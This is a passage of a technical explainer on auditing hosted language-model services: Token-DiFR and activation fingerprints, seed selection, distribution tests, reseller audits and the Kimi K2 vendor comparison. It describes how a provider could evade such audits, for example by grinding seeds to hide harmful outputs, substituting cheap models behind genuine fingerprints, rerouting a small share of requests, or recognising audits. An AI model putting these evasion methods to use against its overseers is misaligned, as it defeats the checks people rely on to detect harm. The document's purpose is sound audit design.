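Now suppose that the noise on the first token is 0.39, so its z is 2.39. The second token still wins on the verifier's machine, but only by 0.01. An honest provider whose GPU computes slightly different logits may select the first token. Because the score is only 0.01, the verifier should accept either token. The third token still trails by 2.1, which is far too much for a small rounding difference to explain.

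The score is infinite if the verifier's own top-k or top-p filter has removed the provider's token, so Karvonen and colleagues cap it. Even in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 2,000 to 2,500 was outside the verifier's filter, presumably because rounding had moved it across the top-k or top-p limit. Numerical noise therefore makes it slightly uncertain which tokens near the limit are permitted.

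A single token is rarely enough to decide whether to reject H₀, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens and rejects H₀ if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it first runs the correct specification on trusted hardware and measures how large the resulting scores are.

### How well the check works

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models, with up to 512 tokens of answer to each of 2,000 ordinary prompts. The declared settings were temperature 1.0, p = 0.95 and k = 50. They then changed one thing at a time and measured how often the provider and the verifier selected the same token, given the same preceding text. The figures for two of the models are:

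| What the provider ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Declared settings, H200 GPU | 99% | 100% |
| Declared settings, A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Declared settings, different serving software | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 99% |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. Quantization stores the cache or the weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but changes the logits.

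Karvonen and colleagues say that over 98% of tokens match exactly, which is true for Llama but not for every honest run of Qwen3 30B. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens match, so the 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds. At many positions, one token is so probable that almost any noise selects it. The evidence about the seed therefore comes from positions where more than one token was reasonably likely.

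The team measured detection with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty run scores higher than a batch from an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3 30B, the hardest of the three models, with honest runs on both types of GPU, the results were:

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
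|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A few paragraphs of text are thus enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The small temperature change is much harder to detect. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of honest batches, detection from 10,000 tokens was no better than chance.

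The match rates explain this weakness. Raising the temperature to 1.1 multiplies the noise by 1.1, which changes only about 1% of Qwen3 30B's tokens. Moving an honest run from an H200 to an A100 changes about 3%. A verifier that has to tolerate both types of GPU must therefore accept larger differences than the temperature error causes. When both sides used the same GPU type, serving software and division of work between GPUs, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the error.

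In one experiment, which resembles Anthropic's fault, the sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama with modest batches. On Qwen3 30B, the average score did not detect the top-2 version, but a measure that counted only the largest scores gave an AUC of 1.0 with 10,000 tokens. Rare faults produce a few large discrepancies, which an average over thousands of tokens can hide.

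Matching the provider's hardware and software reduces the noise, but the check may then repeat the provider's errors. In Anthropic's case, the faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a check that reran it on the same TPUs could have reproduced the error and found nothing wrong. An independent reference on other hardware would have avoided this, but with more numerical noise. A provider would benefit from using both.

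Only someone with the weights can run the check, so Anthropic could have used it on its own servers, but its customers could not. With open weights, a customer can run it without a seed at temperature zero, because the draw then uses no noise. However, a dishonest provider might run the right model only for those requests.

The verifier also needs the exact procedure for drawing tokens, because different programs can draw different tokens from the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens that the main model accepts or replaces. They suggest the provider would have to record what happened to each proposed token.

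### Matching activations do not prove sampling

A provider can also send evidence from the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its logits. A single layer often has more than 4,000 of them for each token. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses them into a short fingerprint. The provider and the verifier share a random matrix P. The provider computes f = Pa from its activations a, and the verifier computes f̂ = Pâ from its own activations â. The score is the distance between f and f̂. Such a random projection roughly preserves distances, so a few numbers are enough for a useful comparison.

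Fingerprints give evidence even at positions where both sides select the same token. For Qwen3 30B, they needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, compared with about 300 for Token-DiFR.

But fingerprints depend on the text and the model, not on how the provider chose the text. Suppose the declared seed leads to the safe refusal on the token tree, but the provider returns the harmful "Sure" text. It can run the correct model over that text and send genuine activations. The verifier runs the same model over the same text, so the fingerprints match. They show that the text is consistent with the model, but not that the model sampled it. In the experiments, when the threshold could flag at most 1% of honest batches, fingerprints from 16 tokens were no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1.

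Fingerprints seem to deter cheating less than Karvonen and colleagues argue, judging by their own figures. Their paper argues that fingerprints still remove the main financial motive, since a provider that answers with a degraded model must also run the correct one, using as much compute and memory as before. But the provider can write the answer with a cheap model and then process the finished text with the correct model in one pass, which is three to five times as fast as generating it. If the cheap model costs a fifth as much to run as the correct one and the single pass costs a quarter as much, the provider still saves more than half, though it needs enough memory for the correct model.

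Token-DiFR would catch this substitution, because most of the cheap model's answers would not match the declared seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where confidence matters most.

### Who chooses the seed

A perfect Token-DiFR score shows only that the declared seed produces the text. A provider that chooses the seed can generate several answers with different seeds, return the one it prefers and declare the seed that produced it, and every token will pass the check.

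A provider that chooses among seeds could distort a safety audit. On the token tree, if the provider tries two seeds and returns a harmful answer only when both seeds produce one, the probability of a harmful output falls from H to H², or from about one run in 17 to one in 283. An auditor would underestimate H by a factor of 17, even though every text was a correct sample for its seed.

A provider could also choose among seeds to make an unlikely answer more common. Trying m seeds gives it the same chance of getting that answer as a user who sends the prompt m times, so with ten seeds it could return a harmful answer on the token tree 46% of the time. Choosing among m seeds can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most m.

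Trying many seeds can take little compute. If the provider wants one particular text, it can run the model over that text once and save the logits. To test a seed, it then only needs to generate the noise and check whether sampling with it selects the text's tokens, and it can reject most seeds after the first few tokens. A text with a probability of one in a million would take about a million such tests, which is far less computation than generating a million full answers.

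A provider usually can't find a seed that produces a chosen long text. In the earlier example with 200 independent steps, a typical text has a probability of 5.8 × 10⁻²⁹, while a 64-bit seed has only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so almost certainly no seed produces that exact text. But the provider may only need to control the opening. On the token tree, the provider would need to try 20 seeds on average to find one whose text starts with S, and 70% of the texts that start with S are harmful. If the provider could declare a new seed for every token, it could produce almost any permitted text, because the number of tries at each step would add instead of multiply.

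The simplest fix is to stop the provider from choosing the seed. Karvonen and colleagues want clients to be able to set the seed for each request, and EigenAI includes the seed in the request that the client signs. This protects a client who wants an honest answer, but not a third party who relies on that answer. Alves and colleagues propose their system for settling prediction markets and insurance claims. If a client with money at stake can choose the seed and run the same model privately, it can look for a seed that gives a favourable ruling and submit only that one.

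When neither side trusts the other, both should contribute to the seed. The client fixes its prompt, and the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to a secret random number. The client then sends its own random number, the provider reveals its secret, and a public formula combines the two numbers into the seed. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot bias the seed. The rules must also penalize a provider that refuses to reveal its number or a client that withdraws its request, since either could otherwise abandon a seed it dislikes and try again.

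## What an outside tester can observe

Most people who test a hosted model have neither its weights nor the random seed used to generate an answer. They send prompts and receive text, sometimes with a few token probabilities. The questions they can answer depend on how much the provider reveals.

### Four levels of access

| What the tester has | Questions the tester can answer |
|---|---|
| Text only | How often do harmful answers appear? Do two services answer differently on average? |
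| Text with a few log-probabilities | How probable was this answer? |
| Full next-token distributions after any opening | Is there a harmful text above the threshold? What are the proven bounds on the harmful-output probability H? |
| Weights, settings and seeds | Did the declared model produce this text? |

Each level also answers the questions in the rows above it.

A tester who sees only text and receives a harmful answer has shown that the service can produce one. But a single appearance is weak evidence of the text's sequence probability, so the tester cannot tell whether the text meets a likelihood threshold. If all n answers are harmless, the tester gets only a statistical upper limit of about 3/n on H.

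Services that report log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) often do so only for the chosen token and a few alternatives. The sum of the chosen tokens' log-probabilities is the logarithm of the answer's sequence probability, provided that the values reflect the service's temperature and truncation. A few alternatives per step are also enough to compute valid bounds like BEAVER's, because BEAVER counts any unreported probability as unresolved. But the bounds soon become wide. If the listed tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step, more than a quarter of the total is unresolved after 32 tokens.

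A tree search such as BOA extends openings that the model would rarely write, so the service must accept an unfinished answer and return the distribution for its next token. If the service reports probabilities only along the answers it samples, the tester cannot choose which openings to extend, however long the lists of probabilities are.

Anyone can run these searches on their own copy of an open-weight model. A tester without the seeds has to compare many answers from a hosted service with many from the copy to check that the service behaves like it.

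### Comparing two collections of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections come from the same distribution. The tester draws answers from a trusted reference and from the service, with the same prompts and decoding settings. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token. The test then combines the average counts into an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

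MMD = average within the reference + average within the service − 2 × average between the two

If both collections come from the same distribution, the MMD is close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the collections many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

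In the customer-support agent example from the first section, each answer is one token. Suppose the service declares a temperature of 1 but runs at 0.5. Two reference answers match 46.7% of the time, two service answers match 76.5% of the time, and a reference answer matches a service answer 57.7% of the time. The true MMD is therefore about 0.08.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five Llama and Mistral models, which continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten continuations per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions with a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When a different model replaced the original, power was 100%, except between some Llama models, where it dropped to about 75%.

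Counting matches position by position ignores how tokens combine, so it can miss differences between models. Suppose one model, asked about a solvent, answers "always ventilate" half the time and "never inhale" the other half. A second model answers "always inhale" and "never ventilate" equally often. At each position, both models produce each word with the same frequency, so the MMD is exactly zero, although the second model's advice is dangerous. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate all distributions, but they chose it because it works well with few samples.

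*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses the reference model's token probabilities. The tester sends each prompt to the service once and draws 100 answers to it from their own copy of the reference model. At each position, the copy's most probable token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made only of rank-1 tokens scores 0 and one with less probable tokens scores higher.

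They then find the percentile of the service's answer among the 100 reference answers. If its score is higher than 93 of the reference scores and equal to none, the percentile is 0.93. A random number breaks any ties. If the service runs the reference model, the percentiles for many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it uses a lower temperature, too many will be near 0. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles depart from an even spread and gives the probability that chance would produce a departure at least that large.

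Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on real user questions, with 100 answers from the service for each test. They simulated a provider that sends some requests to a substitute, and averaged the power over all shares from 0 to 100%:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
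| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, Mistral or Gemma | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Flagging 5% of services at random would score 0.05, so the rank-based test did no better than chance on 8-bit Mistral and Gemma. It did best on hidden instructions meant to make the model ignore its safety training. These instructions changed the answers to ordinary questions enough for both tests to detect them.

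Both methods use many answers to test the distribution they were sampled from, and neither can determine whether a single text is genuine. The correct model produces an answer at or above the 99th percentile of unusualness for about one prompt in a hundred, so one such answer may look suspicious and still be genuine.

### Partial substitution and honest differences

A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is much harder to detect. If it reroutes a share s of requests to another model, the service's distribution differs from the reference by s times the difference between the two models. MMD squares this difference, so rerouting 10% of requests produces only 1% of the MMD of a full substitution.

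A passed test is therefore weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose H is 0.0001 for the reference and 0.0011 for the service. The service is eleven times as likely to give a harmful answer, but the change affects only one run in 1,000 and adds almost nothing to the MMD. To measure H for a service, a tester has to sample that service on harmful requests.

Providers can also evade audits. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression, random substitution and special treatment of benchmark questions helped providers avoid detection. Their own test uses ordinary questions, each sent only once, which makes an audit harder to recognize, but they have not tried it against a provider that knows the method.

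An audit can also wrongly accuse an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists undocumented choices that change an honest provider's output, including temperature, truncation, repetition penalties and default system prompts. A fair audit must therefore allow for several legitimate configurations. Gao and colleagues allowed for two numerical precisions and flagged a service only if it differed from both. However, accepting more configurations makes it easier for a dishonest provider to pass the audit.

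*API-TAIL* proposes looking for individual answers that remain anomalous under the claimed model, because legitimate settings mainly shift how typical the whole batch is. It reports detecting low rates of substitution with few queries.

### Audits of commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested different companies' versions of four Llama models, 31 endpoints in total. They flagged 11, including all of Perplexity's. One of those differed from the reference about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Testing the most expensive endpoint on one set of prompts cost at most $0.93. The results describe the services as they were two years ago.

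A test may flag a service because of a trivial fault. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral 7B in every trial because the service omitted the space at the start of each answer. The missing space did not cause the rank-based test to flag the service. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they send requests. The paper identified 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. A fingerprinting tool sent each endpoint selected questions and matched the answers to the closest known model. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised.

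Some of these mismatches may be mistakes by the tool. In two of them, it matched GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, and a reseller trying to save money would have no reason to supply the larger model. But a correct match does not guarantee the same behaviour as the official service. The tool matched Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's official service.

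Zhang and colleagues also compared safety results. Under one jailbreak attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official service and 0.67–0.68 through the resellers. Under another attack, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 at one reseller. A researcher who relied on a reseller could therefore make the named model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

In a controlled trial, the MMD test missed 18.67% of known substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest services. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating a pass as certification.

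*KBF* (2026) presents an audit method that uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint to compare resellers with the official service. The method is designed to tolerate changes to system prompts and decoding settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses only the returned text to estimate what share of requests a gateway reroutes.

### The Kimi K2 comparison

Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi K2 models, compared other companies' versions with its own service. For the November 2025 results in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it used 4,000 requests in which the model could call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a search engine. It measured how well a vendor's decisions to call a tool matched the official service's using an F1 score, which combines the share of the vendor's calls that the official service also made with the share of official calls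 that the vendor reproduced. It also measured the share of calls in the required format.

Even repeated runs of the official service did not match each other perfectly. For K2 Thinking, their average F1 was 76%, so Moonshot AI set the acceptable level at 73%. Novita (72.2%) and Chutes (68.1%) fell below it. For an earlier model, K2 0905, the average was 84% and the acceptable level was 80%. Groq (69.5%) and Nebius (50.6%) fell below that.

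The two measures detect different faults. Groq's calls for K2 0905 were all in the correct format, although its decisions matched poorly. The open-source program vLLM passed the decision measure, but only 76% of its calls were in the correct format.

Low scores are weak evidence of a substituted model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which covers a later and broader set of checks, says that misused decoding parameters caused a significant portion of the anomalous benchmark scores users had reported. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends updated chat templates, which format messages and tools for the model.

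Moonshot AI's official service also corrects the names of earlier tool calls before passing a conversation to the model. Because the comparison used this service as its reference, a vendor that ran the weights correctly but without such corrections could still score worse. Moonshot AI competes for customers with the vendors it scores, so an independent replication would be useful.

### What the visible text conceals

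A tester who sees only text cannot tell which tokens produced it. Suppose a model must not reveal the door code 4071, which it can write as "407" and "1" or as "40" and "71". The first sequence has probability 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 and the second 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If these are the only token sequences that produce the code, it appears with probability 0.011. With a threshold of 0.01, an oracle that considers each token sequence separately would return Unsat, even though the string's total probability is above the threshold.

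Sampling the text gives the combined probability automatically, and H also includes both sequences. A claim about what users read needs this combined probability, whether the test concerns the model alone or the deployed service. A seed-based check needs the exact tokens. Converting "4071" back into tokens might produce the wrong sequence and cause a false alarm, so the provider should return the tokens with the text.

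A tester may see less of what a reasoning model generates, because a service may show only a summary of the chain of reasoning or nothing at all. H averages over all possible chains. Suppose that 99% of chains end with a plan to refuse and lead to a harmful answer with probability 0.001, while the other 1% end with a plan to comply and lead to one with probability 0.9. H is then about 0.01. Even with the full next-token distribution for the visible answer, a tester would usually estimate 0.001, because that distribution depends on the one chain the service sampled.

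Sampling final answers measures the service, with each hidden reasoning chain contributing in proportion to how often it occurs. These samples are enough to assess harm in the answers users see, but a claim about the model's whole output also requires examining the reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses reasoning summaries as its only evidence of which model is running. Summaries may help identify the model, but they cannot establish that the full reasoning was safe, because a harmless summary could omit forbidden material.

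An output filter changes what the tester measures. On the token tree, the model gives a harmful answer with probability H = 0.0594. If a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers, users receive one in about 0.6% of runs. Sampling the service estimates this lower rate, while a calculation from the weights gives H. A blocked answer may look just like a refusal, so the tester may not be able to tell from the text whether the model or the filter prevented the harm.

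A safety claim for customers who always use the filter should be based on the service's figure. If the provider releases the weights or lets some customers turn the filter off, the model's figure matters too. That figure also indicates how much harm would get through if the filter failed.

Unknown system prompts and decoding settings make the result harder to generalize. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider or an app developer places before the user's message. Two products built on the same model may use different prompts, so a test of one product measures only that product, and the result remains valid only while its configuration stays the same. A tester who makes a claim about the model itself has to specify which configurations the claim covers.

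### What providers could reveal, and at what cost

Releasing full next-token distributions would let outsiders search for harmful texts and calculate bounds. But attackers could run the same searches, and competitors would get much more information per request for copying the model. A provider could reduce these risks by giving the distributions only to approved testers. Those testers would still have to trust the distributions because, as with activation fingerprints, the provider could compute them with the correct model but generate the answer with a cheaper one.

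Seeds reveal little about the weights, so providers have less reason to withhold the seeds. However, seeds help only testers who also have the weights, and making outputs exactly reproducible can slow the servers.

Trusted hardware could provide evidence without exposing the weights. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the program and weights it has loaded. The provider has to adopt suitable hardware, and users have to trust its manufacturer. The signature doesn't show that the program is correct. Anthropic's faulty sampling code could have run under a valid signature, because it was the code Anthropic had deployed.

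An auditor with access to the weights, the real settings and a way to turn off the filter could measure both the model and the service. The provider would have to protect its trade secrets and its users' data, and the auditor would have to repeat the audit after any significant change. Giving outside testers access to open models need not be expensive. Kimi's team says its full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The team also gives hosting companies early access to new models so that they can fix faults before release.

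For a closed model, the auditor could also supervise a reference service that runs the inspected version. Customers could then send it their own prompts and compare its answers with those they normally receive. That would make it harder for the provider to recognize an audit, and customers would not need the weights or the seeds.
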